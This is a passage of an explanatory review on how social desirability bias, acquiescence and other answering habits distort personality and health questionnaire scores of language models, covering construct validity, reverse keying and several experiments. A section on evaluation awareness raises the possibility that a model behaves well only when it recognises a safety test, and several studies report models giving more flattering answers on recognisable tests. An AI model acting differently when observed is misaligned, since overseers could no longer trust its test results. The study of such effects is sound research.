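# Social Desirability Bias and Response Patterns in Psychological Tests of Language Models

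## What a test score is meant to measure, and what else can produce it

Researchers test large language models with questionnaires and choice tasks that psychologists give to people, including personality inventories, value surveys, moral and political questionnaires and gambling tasks. They add up a model's answers and report the total as a trait or value of that model. The results matter outside psychology. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) point out in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that a model's character affects how usable it is and that its willingness to take risks matters for safety. Some social scientists also use models in place of human participants.

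Suppose a model is asked to rate the statement "I care about how other people feel" from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), and answers 5. It gives 4s and 5s to nine similar statements, for an average of 4.7, and the researcher concludes that the model is highly agreeable. The model may indeed be patient and considerate with its users in all sorts of conversations, but the researcher can't tell that from the score alone. A model that gives whatever answer most people would approve of would also score 4.7, however it behaved elsewhere. So would a model that tends to pick high numbers, which might also have given a 5 to "I enjoy insulting people" if the test had included it.

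### Construct validity

Some tests can be checked against an outside standard. An employer who has applicants stack blocks can later see whether the high scorers make good workers, without needing to know what the block test measures. Nobody can check a test of anxiety or agreeableness this way, because no single observable thing is equivalent to either trait. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls such an attribute a construct, meaning one that the tester postulates and assumes test performance reflects. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the construct and not something else.

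Their worked example begins with a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relation.) This correlation is enough if the tester only wants to predict sweating. But a tester who says that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X could instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would also sweat at the news. In the example, X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results make it hard to maintain that X measures ambition.

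Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations around a construct its nomological network. One scale they discuss came from work with psychiatric patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot somebody, professional actors and high school dropouts also scored high on it. Defining the construct by any one of these groups would be silly, but together they give a rough outline of it.

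The two authors wanted testers to set upper and lower limits on how much of a test score reflects the trait it is meant to measure, rather than simply declare the test valid. Suppose a test of creativity, defined as having nothing to do with knowledge, correlates at 0.40 with an arithmetic test. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity score comes from something other than creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on creative problems in a laboratory, 36 per cent is a tentative lower limit for the share that does reflect creativity. That share would then lie between 36 and 84 per cent.

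An experimenter can also find an upper limit on a test's validity by changing its instructions. Cronbach and Meehl mention giving the same people a test twice, telling them first to answer truthfully and then to look good to an employer. If the two sets of scores differ widely, there is a limit to how far the test can reflect anyone's typical behaviour. Seventy years later, researchers run much the same experiment on language models.

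### Rating scales, keying and internal consistency

The most common personality tests for models, as for people, measure the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and distress). They use Likert items, which are statements that the respondent rates on an ordered scale, such as 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Agreeing with a forward-keyed item, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, indicates more of the trait, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I keep my cool", indicates less. Before adding up the answers, the tester flips those to reverse-keyed items, which on a five-point scale means subtracting each from 6. The inventory that Meyer and colleagues used has 300 items, and its neuroticism scale has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items. Many other tests have few or no reverse-keyed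 items.

On a ten-item agreeableness scale with only forward-keyed items, a respondent that answers 4 to everything scores 4.0, which looks like a fairly agreeable character. If a second respondent always answers 2 and a third always answers 5, every pair of items correlates at 1 across the three, because each respondent gives the same answer to every item.

Internal consistency is how strongly the items of a test correlate with one another, and psychologists often report it as Cronbach's alpha. For k items with equal variances and an average correlation of r, alpha equals kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With ten items and an average correlation of 1, alpha is 1, its maximum, even if none of the answers depended on what the items were about.

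If five of the ten items are replaced with reverse-keyed ones, the respondent that always answers 4 scores 4 on the five original items and, after reverse scoring, 2 on the other five, for an average of 3.0. The respondent that always answers 2 and the one that always answers 5 also average 3.0. Of the 45 pairs of items, 25 now correlate at −1, and the average correlation falls from 1 to about −0.11.

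Some real models behave like these imaginary ones. Of the 56 that Meyer and colleagues tested, five gave the same number to every item of the personality inventory. On instruments with almost no reverse-keyed items, alpha across the whole panel reached 0.85 to 0.96, which a psychologist would ordinarily take as a sign of a coherent trait. But a shared habit of answering would produce similar values, and alpha alone cannot distinguish it from a real trait. Cronbach and Meehl had already warned that "High internal consistency may lower validity". High correlations between items support a test only where the theory of the trait calls for them, and they can come from irrelevant sources. They noted that much of the score on one test of reasoning from data came from some people's preference for answering "probably true" over "certainly true", whatever the item.

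Reverse-keyed items also have drawbacks. In *The Self-Report Method*, a guide for personality researchers, Paulhus and Vazire recommend keying half the items each way but note that this lowers alpha even in people. Mixed keying can also make a single trait look like two, one for each direction, because items keyed the same way correlate more strongly with each other than with the rest. Good reversals are sometimes hard to write because, for example, a person can deny being cheerful without being gloomy.

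### Answering habits

In articles of 1946 and 1950, before his paper with Meehl, Cronbach described response sets, which are habits or passing dispositions that make a person answer differently than they would if the same content were presented in another form. Samuel Messick's encyclopedia article *Response Sets* lists twelve kinds, including a readiness to guess and a preference for speed over accuracy. Psychologists later reserved the term "response style" for habits that last over time and across tests. The habits below matter most for language models.

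Social desirability bias is a shift of answers away from what is accurate and towards what is socially approved. For the Big Five, the approved direction is fairly clear. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) treats high agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness as desirable, along with low neuroticism. A desirable answer is not biased if it is accurate, as when a kind person reports being kind. Psychologists have never fully settled how much desirable answering is accurate in this way. Messick thought it unlikely that people lie on so many items, particularly in research where nothing is at stake. He also doubted that accurate self-description would match desirability so closely on so many different questionnaires. One alternative he offers is that people are sincerely biased in their own favour.

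Response bias is a tendency to favour one end of a scale, or one option, whatever the question says. Acquiescence is a bias toward agreeing. Paulhus and Vazire observe that the items on most anxiety scales list symptoms, so a respondent who ticks them all may be very anxious or may just tend to agree. Other people tend to disagree with everything. Messick adds that acquiescence operates mainly when respondents are unsure of the answer or find the item vague. If that carries over to models, personality inventories are a poor way to measure their traits, since a statement like "I like to go to parties" has no obvious answer for a program.

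Extreme responding is the tendency to use the ends of the scale, and midpoint responding is the tendency to stay in the middle. A single extreme rating doesn't show whether the respondent has a strong opinion or just tends to choose 1s and 5s. A midpoint rating is also ambiguous. Messick suggests that respondents may choose it because they are evasive, undecided or indifferent, or because they understand the label differently. A model that answers 3 to the item about parties could be doing so for any of these reasons, or because it treats the question as one that does not apply.

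A response-form effect is a change in the answer caused by differences in option order, labels or answer words that don't affect the meaning. For instance, a model choosing between two lotteries may prefer whichever is labeled B. If B is the riskier lottery in every question, the model will seem risk-seeking. Meyer and colleagues therefore treat a set of choices like a set of statements, and want the risky option labeled A in some problems and B in others.

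These habits distort correlations as well as averages. In *Response Styles in Survey Research*, Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas review how each habit affects survey data and describe a study in which people's concern for their health correlated at 0.28 with their ethnocentrism. After the researchers corrected for response styles, the correlation fell to 0.02. In general, habits of agreeing and habits of disagreeing both make unrelated scales look related.

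The table shows what several respondents would score on the ten-item agreeableness scale, first with every item forward-keyed and then with half of them reverse-keyed.

| Respondent | Ten forward-keyed items | Five forward, five reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable and accurate: 4 to kind statements, 2 to unkind ones | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Gives the approved answer: 5 to kind, 1 to unkind | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Mildly agreeable, but uses only 1 and 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
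| Agrees with everything: always 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Always takes the midpoint | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Always takes the first option, where the list starts with 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Always takes the first option, where the list starts with 5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Reversing half the items exposes respondents that ignore content. Meyer and colleagues turn the same arithmetic into an equation that separates trait from response habit. Reversal doesn't detect a respondent that gives the socially approved answer, because that respondent reads every item and changes its answer when the item is reversed, just as an agreeable respondent would. A score of 3.0 is also ambiguous, since a moderately agreeable respondent answering honestly would get it too.

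How much a bias matters also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Paulhus and Vazire note that survey researchers worry about a bias even if everybody has it to the same degree, because it shifts the overall percentage. Personality researchers worry mainly when people differ in it. Similarly, if every model's self-rated agreeableness is half a point too high, researchers can still rank the models by agreeableness, but they can't conclude from the scores that models are more agreeable than people.

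### Several methods, and several kinds of flattery

If one questionnaire cannot separate a trait from a way of answering, researchers can also measure the trait in another way. Campbell and Fiske (1959) developed this approach in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They argued that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and that both affect the score. They defined reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between two very different ones. They proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits, even when the measures of different traits share a method.

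The tables that Campbell and Fiske assembled from the literature were mostly discouraging. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The correlation between the two traits was high largely because both were measured by ratings. Campbell and Fiske quote Cronbach's judgment that "Response sets always lower the logical validity of a test", but they concede that a response tendency one tester wants to remove may be the trait another wants to measure. The same is true for models, since a researcher who wants to know how readily a model agrees with people has no reason to remove its acquiescence.

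Researchers disagree about how much response styles matter. In 1965 the psychologist Leonard Rorer called them a great myth, and Paulhus and Vazire still list the size of acquiescence effects as disputed. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas lean toward the view that response styles matter, citing studies in which people's styles stayed stable over a year and acquiescence stayed stable over four years.

Psychologists have built scales to catch flattering answers by asking about virtues that hardly anybody has. Delroy Paulhus's *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984) gave research on these answers its modern form by splitting them into impression management, a deliberate effort to look good to others, and self-deception, a favourable view of oneself that the respondent believes. One of its studies compared anonymous answers with public ones. Scores on the scales most closely tied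 to impression management rose the most in public. Paulhus recommended correcting personality tests for impression management but not for self-deception. Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding* describes a later version with four measures, which also distinguishes agentic content (roughly, claims to be capable) from communal content (claims to be good to others).

"Bias", then, does not imply an intention to deceive, even in people. People who deceive themselves answer sincerely, and those who agree with statements regardless of content may be tired or puzzled by the question. There is even less reason to infer intent from bias in a model. The five models that gave the same number in response to 300 statements were not trying to impress anyone, and a model that calls itself considerate may only be continuing a pattern from its training. Experiments are needed to tell whether models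 ever adjust their answers for an audience in a way that resembles impression management.

### When the respondent is a model

A tester can give a model each question in a fresh conversation, with no trace of the earlier ones. This is a great advantage over testing people, who remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent with them. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ran a Big Five questionnaire both with each item in a new context window (the text the model has before it when it answers) and with all the earlier items and answers in view. When each item has its own window, agreement between answers cannot come from the model copying its earlier answers. A tester can also repeat an item in different words or with the options reversed, and the model will not notice the repetition or get bored.

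According to Paulhus and Vazire, one of the main reasons for asking people about themselves is that they have watched their own behaviour for years, including what they do in private, and know their own thoughts. A model in a fresh conversation has no record of its previous ones, so anything it can report about its usual behaviour must come from its training or from what the tester put in the prompt.

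A model may also have seen the test in its training text, since psychologists publish their inventories, often with the scoring rules. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models on four widely used inventories, in English, and found that they could recall items, understood the scoring and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. This doesn't show that they adjust their answers whenever they are given a questionnaire, but it does make them comparable to coached pupils. Cronbach and Meehl held that if coaching raises test scores without improving schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of ability. The corresponding check for a model is whether its behavior in other tasks is consistent with its score. Meyer and colleagues found that answers depended less on the direction of keying in the personality inventory than in tests of risk-taking.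 They suspect that familiarity explains the difference, as there is probably less published text about the risk-taking tests.

Post-training, which follows pretraining and turns a text predictor into an assistant, teaches a model both how to behave and how to talk about itself. Okada and colleagues find it unsurprising that models describe themselves in glowing terms, given that developers tune most of them to be helpful and inoffensive. But the same tuning may also make a model more helpful, in which case the glowing description is partly true. Similarly, Paulhus and Vazire note that a flattering self-presentation, with enough repetition or reward, can become part of a person's real self-image, so that a once biased answer becomes honest. A model's self-description might also not match its behaviour, if training shaped one more than the other. The questionnaire alone isn't enough to determine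 which has happened.

Researchers disagree about who the respondent is. A human test describes individuals, and psychologists validate it on a population of them. Sühr and colleagues asked whether a model is an individual whose answers vary a little, or a population from which each conversation draws a new member. Meyer and colleagues treated each of 56 models as one respondent in its default state, with the randomness in its choice of words turned off. Okada and colleagues had each of nine models play the same 50 invented people, whose Big Five profiles the researchers had written. Both designs produce correlations and trait scores, but Meyer's scores describe differences between models, while Okada's describe differences between characters that a single model can play. A model might give clearly different answers for each character without having a stable character of its own.

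Using a human psychological test on models assumes measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of a trait have the same probabilities of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Formally, F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), where x is the answers, w the trait and v the group. Psychologists test this before they use a questionnaire in a new country. Sühr and colleagues tested it on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, models from 2023, and found that the answers did not group into five traits as human answers do. The models also often answered "agree" both to statements that they were extraverted and to statements that they were introverted. The researchers concluded that either these models had no personality in the human sense or the questionnaires measured something else in them, and that in either case the tests were no use for models.

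That conclusion is about the instrument and leaves open whether a model has stable dispositions of some other kind. Meyer and colleagues, whose results cast doubt on the existing profiles, warn against deciding too early that models have none, and would prefer tests designed for models. Okada and colleagues interpret a score more modestly, as a tendency to respond in a certain way to standard prompts, and make no claim about inner dispositions. Even under this interpretation, a score has to stay stable when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter, and to predict what a model will do, it also has to match the model's behavior outside the questionnaire.

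## Experiments that change how much the questions look like a test

Researchers can look for social desirability bias without knowing a model's true traits by keeping the questions the same and changing what surrounds them. A statement such as "I get stressed out easily" could come up in almost any conversation, but twenty statements like it in a row, with instructions to rate each one from 1 to 5, are obviously a personality test. If a model describes itself more favourably in the test than in conversation, at most one of its two descriptions of the same traits can be accurate.

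### One item at a time, or twenty

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), later published in *PNAS Nexus*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues reported the first controlled demonstration of such a shift. They gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 items. Each batch began a new conversation, so the model saw only that batch's items. The instructions resembled those for human participants but also asked for exactly as many numbers as there were items.

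The scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 shifted towards the socially desirable end on all five traits. The table gives its average scores over 30 runs. The last column divides each change by the standard deviation of human scores, a measure of how widely people differ on the trait.

| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +0.96 | 1.42 |
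| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −0.85 | 1.11 |
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +0.77 | 1.40 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +0.77 | 1.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.73 | 0.89 |

Based on the paper's trait-by-trait table, the average change is 0.82 points, or 1.20 human standard deviations. That would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile. The paper's text and other figures give slightly different averages.

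For the comparison between models, Salecha and colleagues used batches of 1 and 10.

| Model | Average change in points | In human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

They concluded that larger and more recent models are more biased. That holds within each company's models: GPT-4 shifted more than GPT-3.5, Llama 3 more than Llama 2, and Claude 3 Opus more than the smaller Haiku. It holds less well across companies, since Haiku shifted less than the older GPT-3.5. The paper's abstract overstates the difference between GPT-4 and Llama 3, because it gives GPT-4's change from 1 to 20 items (1.20) alongside Llama 3's change from 1 to 10 (0.98). The paper dates all the experiments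 to August to December 2023, which can't be right for Claude 3 or Llama 3, as both came out in 2024.

### Why the answers changed

Salecha and colleagues think the models infer that someone is evaluating them and adjust their answers accordingly. They tested whether the models could make that inference by showing them randomly chosen items and asking where the items came from. With five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time, PaLM 2 did so 55 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 45 per cent. The models that recognised the survey most often also tended to shift their answers more, but the pattern was not consistent. Claude 3 recognised the survey about as reliably as GPT-4, but even the larger Claude 3 model shifted by only 0.62 standard deviations, compared with 1.06 for GPT-4.

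A larger batch also lets the model see more of the other items and more of its own earlier answers. It may then just be keeping its answers consistent, for example by describing itself as punctual after describing itself as fairly organised. *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, an announcement from St John's College, Cambridge, of a different research project, gives this reason for distrusting prompts that contain a whole questionnaire, where each answer builds on the one before.

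In one condition, Salecha et al. told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey and then gave it a single item, so it had no earlier answers to be consistent with. Its scores still moved towards the approved end, by about as much as they did with five items and no announcement. The effect therefore doesn't require consistency, though consistency may still contribute to the rest of the shift in longer batches. Consistency also would not easily explain the direction of the change for extraversion, where GPT-4 started at exactly 3.00, leaning neither way.

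The naming condition is weaker evidence that evaluation in particular causes the shift. From the words "Big Five", the model can infer that someone is assessing it, but also what sort of text it is continuing. Its training text contains many completed questionnaires and descriptions of personality, most of them about people. GPT-4 may have switched from answering as a program to answering as a typical test-taker, without anything that corresponds to concern about the result. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could name the survey while varying who will read the answers or what depends on them. This would be closer to the experiments on instructed faking. Stanford HAI's *large language models just want to be liked*, the university's own account of the work, describes models as exhibiting a desire to appear likable. The experiment measured a shift in ratings, and a desire is only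 one possible explanation for it.

The other controls rule out some simpler explanations. The researchers paraphrased the items by hand, in case the models were recalling answers to familiar sentences, and found a similar shift. A paraphrased personality test is still easy to recognise, though, so this control rules out word-for-word memory but not recognition of the test. Shuffling the items across the whole questionnaire or within each trait made little difference. Varying the temperature, which controls the randomness in the model's choice of words, from 0 to 1.2 also made little difference.

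GPT-4's average shift fell from 0.81 points to 0.38, or from 1.22 human standard deviations to 0.54, when Salecha and colleagues used negations to make every item on the questionnaire reverse-keyed. (These figures come from the paper's comparison of keying schemes, where the starting shift is 0.01 points lower than the one given above.) A version with only forward-keyed items gave a shift of 0.76 points, almost the same as the original.

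Acquiescence alone can't explain the original result. If GPT-4 had only agreed more when it saw more items, the effects on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items would have largely cancelled, and neuroticism would not have fallen while the other four traits rose. A mixture of acquiescence and desirability doesn't fit well either. Growing agreement could have reduced the shift in the all-reversed version, but it should also have increased the shift in the all-forward version for every trait except neuroticism. The average shift in that version hardly changed. The negations may explain the smaller shift in the all-reversed version, since a model might respond less decisively to "I do not worry about things" than to "I am relaxed". Meyer and colleagues examine the keying problem in a much larger panel of 56 models.

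Salecha and colleagues also report that the answers were internally consistent, with an alpha above 0.8 for each trait and above 0.93 for all 100 items together. The second figure does not require the items to be closely related, because with 100 items an average correlation of 0.12 is enough to produce an alpha of 0.93. A general lean towards approved answers could produce a correlation that small across five unrelated traits.

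The experiment shows how much GPT-4's score depends on the presentation, but it can't show which presentation gives the more accurate score. The one-item answers, usually treated as the honest baseline, gave scores between 2.87 and 3.64, all close to the midpoint of 3. A respondent that ignored the content of a questionnaire keyed in both directions would also score roughly 3. GPT-4 may have chosen 3 for many items because a lone question about stress or parties hardly applies to a program, and started to describe itself only when the larger batch made the task clear. That self-description could still be too flattering.

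### Health questionnaires

O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, applied the same idea to questionnaires that doctors use. The GAD-7 asks seven questions about anxiety, the PHQ-9 asks nine about depression, the AUDIT asks about drinking, and the FANTASTIC assessment covers lifestyle. Higher scores are worse on the first three and better on the last. In April 2025, O'Malley gave the questionnaires to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, asking the questions either one per conversation or all together. Each model completed each version 100 times. Some models occasionally refused questions about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and O'Malley discarded those refusals and tried again.

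Presenting the questions together produced healthier answers in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire. Both exceptions were on the drinking questionnaire, where GPT-4o barely changed and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking, with its score rising from 2.5 to 5.2. The table gives the range of average scores across models, along with general population averages from earlier surveys.

| Questionnaire | One question at a time | All together | General population |
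|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7 (anxiety, 0 to 21) | 13.0 to 15.8 | 7.6 to 10.1 | about 3 |
| PHQ-9 (depression, 0 to 27) | 13.5 to 17.5 | 5.6 to 11.2 | about 3 |
| AUDIT (drinking), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 2.5 to 3.0 | 2.7 to 5.2 | 3.8 |
| AUDIT (drinking), o1 and o1-mini | 11.7 to 13.1 | 7.2 to 10.3 | 3.8 |
| FANTASTIC (lifestyle, out of 100) | 59.6 to 64.4 | 70.8 to 75.2 | 73.9 |

O'Malley's prompt told the models to imagine being "a random member of the public" rather than to describe themselves, so human averages give a rough standard for judging the answers. By that standard, the answers to the complete questionnaires were mostly better. The isolated questions produced scores indicating moderate to severe anxiety, which a typical member of the public doesn't have, and lifestyle scores well below the population average. With the complete questionnaires, the lifestyle scores were close to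 average. Much of the shift therefore seems to be towards accuracy, whereas social desirability bias makes answers less accurate. O'Malley rightly uses the human averages only for orientation, because the surveys covered particular populations and nobody knows what age, sex or nationality a model gives its random person. But the gaps on the anxiety and depression questionnaires are so large that only a very unusual imagined public could account for them.

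O'Malley still considers evaluation the simplest explanation but lists two others. A complete questionnaire may push the model towards a more formal, clinical style of answer whether or not it infers an evaluation, or a mixture of grim and mild questions may pull the answers towards the middle of the scale. The data give little support to midpoint responding as a full explanation. It might explain some of the high anxiety scores when questions were asked one at a time, where the average answer was about 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. It doesn't explain the drinking scores, which run from 0 to 40. They were well below the midpoint of 20 in both formats, and the reasoning models' scores fell further from it when the questions were asked together. O'Malley argues against the alternatives largely from Salecha's naming condition, but concedes that it came from a personality inventory and may not carry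 over. O'Malley proposes, as one cleaner experiment, hiding the health questions among neutral filler, so that the prompt stays the same length and only the evaluative purpose changes.

The reported effect sizes also need care because they depend on which spread is used for comparison. The difference in GPT-4o mini's anxiety scores is 8.6 times the spread between repeated runs, but only 2.4 times the spread between people. The first number is so large mainly because a model gives nearly the same answers every time, which makes a hundred runs closer to one respondent answering a hundred times than to a hundred respondents.

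The size of the shift also varied by model and by test, which rules out any simple correction. GPT-4o mini's scores changed most on anxiety and depression, and o1's changed least. On drinking, o1's score changed most, falling from a level that would suggest hazardous drinking in a person (8 or more) to just below 8.

### Chatbots as therapy clients

Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, gave newer models the same anxiety questionnaire as part of simulated therapy. The researchers played the therapist and told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that each was the client. They asked each model open questions about its past, relationships and work, offered reassurance along the way, and then gave it more than twenty standard questionnaires. Anthropic's Claude repeatedly declined the role and said that it had no feelings to report. The researchers do not claim that the other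 models have feelings.

They presented each questionnaire in two ways, with one question per turn and with all the questions at once. On the GAD-7, a score of 10 to 14 counts as moderate anxiety in people, and 15 or more counts as severe. The GAD-7 scores were as follows.

| Model | One question per turn | Whole questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Extended Thinking | 12 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, Standard | 7 | 0 |
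| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast Beta | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 |

ChatGPT behaved as Salecha's account predicts. On a worry questionnaire, the Extended Thinking version scored 80 out of 80 when the questions came one at a time and 16, the lowest possible score, when they came together. Khadangi and colleagues attribute this difference to the model recognizing the test, because ChatGPT and Grok often identified the questionnaires when given all the questions at once. But Gemini often identified them too and still reported symptoms, and both Gemini versions scored higher on anxiety when given the whole questionnaire.

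Salecha and O'Malley started a new conversation for each isolated question, so their models had earlier answers in context only when the questions came in a batch. In this comparison, the questions came in successive turns of one conversation, so the model had its earlier answers in context in both formats. The whole-questionnaire format differed by showing the model all the questions before its first answer. Consistency with previous answers is therefore a less likely explanation for ChatGPT's drop to zero. However, the comparison has only one score for each version of a model, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the test were repeated.

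The results also fail a check of the kind Campbell and Fiske recommended. A respondent with severe anxiety should also score high on neuroticism, but all three model families had comparatively low neuroticism scores on the Big Five inventory, even Gemini, which scored near the maximum on the worry questionnaire. Gemini's two scores can't both reflect a general disposition to worry. Models may produce approved answers more readily on a familiar personality inventory than on a clinical symptom list in a therapy session.

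In a separate experiment with 200 sessions, Khadangi and colleagues measured how much a model's earlier answers shape its later ones. They asked open questions, either all in one conversation or each in a fresh one, and counted themes such as shame, punishment and fear of replacement. Overall, removing the history made little difference (a standardised difference of 0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.41), and the first answer contained 2.33 themes on average in both conditions. But over successive questions, the count rose in continuous conversations and fell in fresh ones. Earlier answers seem to have amplified a pattern that was there from the start. The answers were stories rather than ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the shift in Salecha's larger batches came from consistency, but it makes it plausible that some of it did.

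### Changing the language or the settings

Changing a questionnaire's language can change the answers even when it looks equally like a test in both languages. According to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, researchers in China published an experiment in *Royal Society Open Science* in which they gave a 60-item Big Five inventory to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and the French chatbot Le Chat. They tested every model in English and Chinese, and Le Chat in French as well. They repeated each test 30 times and found that the language alone could considerably change the traits reflected in the answers.

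Several things change along with the language. Translated items may be easier or harder to agree with, speakers of the two languages may approve of different answers (on how far to praise oneself, for example), and the model learned each language from different text. The experiment therefore can't separate a change in desirability from a change in meaning. Either way, a personality score from the English version may not describe the model when it answers in Chinese.

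Other changes have much less effect. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (2026) tested three OpenAI models on the Big Five Inventory, 20 times each. Temperature and reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before it answers) affected the spread of the scores but left the averages largely unchanged. If flattering answers came from deliberate reasoning about the evaluator, one might expect more reasoning to make them more flattering, but there was little sign of that.

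GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for openness (human average 3.98), 4.69 for conscientiousness (3.55), 4.27 for agreeableness (3.66) and 2.11 for neuroticism (3.04). This newer model therefore still showed the socially desirable profile, except in extraversion, where it scored 3.10, slightly below the human average of 3.18. A general tendency to give desirable answers should have raised extraversion too, as it did for GPT-4 in Salecha's experiment. Perhaps the developers trained GPT-5 to be more reserved, or perhaps the model treats sociability as less of a virtue in an assistant. A single presentation of the questionnaire can't distinguish these possibilities or show how far the other four scores depend on the model recognising the test.

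### Recognising a test and answering differently

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters well beyond personality questionnaires, because a model that can tell a safety test from ordinary use could behave well only in the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this ability on 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. People and models did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on chats.

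That experiment showed that models can recognise tests when asked, but it did not measure whether recognising a test changes their behaviour. Salecha's recognition rates have the same limitation, since the researchers asked about the source of the items separately from asking for ratings. Across a handful of models, the newer and larger ones both recognise the survey more often and shift their answers more, but this correlation could easily come from some other difference between old and new models.

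The most direct evidence on questionnaires comes from another therapy experiment. Khadangi and colleagues gave the GAD-7 one question at a time in 100 sessions, 25 for each of four interviewer styles, and changed only the interviewer's manner. At the end they asked the model to name the questionnaire, and it was right every time. The average anxiety score was 13.1 with a warm therapist, 14.0 with one who reflected and reframed each answer, as in cognitive therapy, and 0.04 with a neutral interviewer. It was 0 with an interviewer who declined to engage emotionally, excluding one session in which the model refused to answer the items.

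Recognition of the questionnaire was the same in all four conditions, so it can't explain a difference of 14 points on a 21-point scale. It also didn't guarantee a low score, since the models reported moderate or severe anxiety in 80 per cent of sessions with the warm therapist and 96 per cent of those with the cognitive one. The researchers asked for the questionnaire's name only after the last item, so the models may not have identified it when they answered the first. But seven standard questions about anxiety are easy to recognize, and the models scored near zero with a neutral interviewer in the same one-at-a-time format in which ChatGPT and Gemini had scored high in the client role.

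A broader idea of social approval, in which the approved answer depends on who seems to be asking, could explain these results. A warm therapist invites a client to admit to distress, so a model that follows the cues in a conversation will report some, just as it may present itself as conscientious and even-tempered when the prompt looks like a personnel test. Answers would then be able to shift in either direction, not only towards the healthy end, which makes the explanation harder to test. To support it, researchers would have to predict which answer each interviewer's manner encourages, then check that the model's ratings match the prediction on questions where the socially approved answer and the expected one differ.

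## Separating traits from answering habits with reverse-keyed questions

Reverse-keyed items can reveal an answering habit that stays the same in every setting, such as leaning towards "agree". Changing how much a questionnaire looks like a test can't reveal such a habit, because it only shows whether a model's answers depend on the setting.

Sühr and colleagues measured the habit of agreeing with items regardless of their content in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and compared the results with the answers of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. They flipped the answers to the reverse-keyed items, then subtracted the average of those items from the average of the forward-keyed ones to get a score they called "agree bias". A respondent who answers consistently scores about 0. One who answers 5 to everything scores 4, because the forward-keyed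 items average 5 and the flipped ones average 1.

People's agree bias averaged close to 0, while GPT-4's was 0.6 and that of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reached 1.5. A value of 1.5 is very rare in people (p < 0.005), but GPT-4's value was within the normal human range, higher than that of 89 per cent of people. Three models are too few to show how much of the difference between models' scores comes from agree bias, a question Meyer and colleagues took up in June 2026.

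### Splitting an answer into trait and bias

Meyer and colleagues describe each answer with one equation:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

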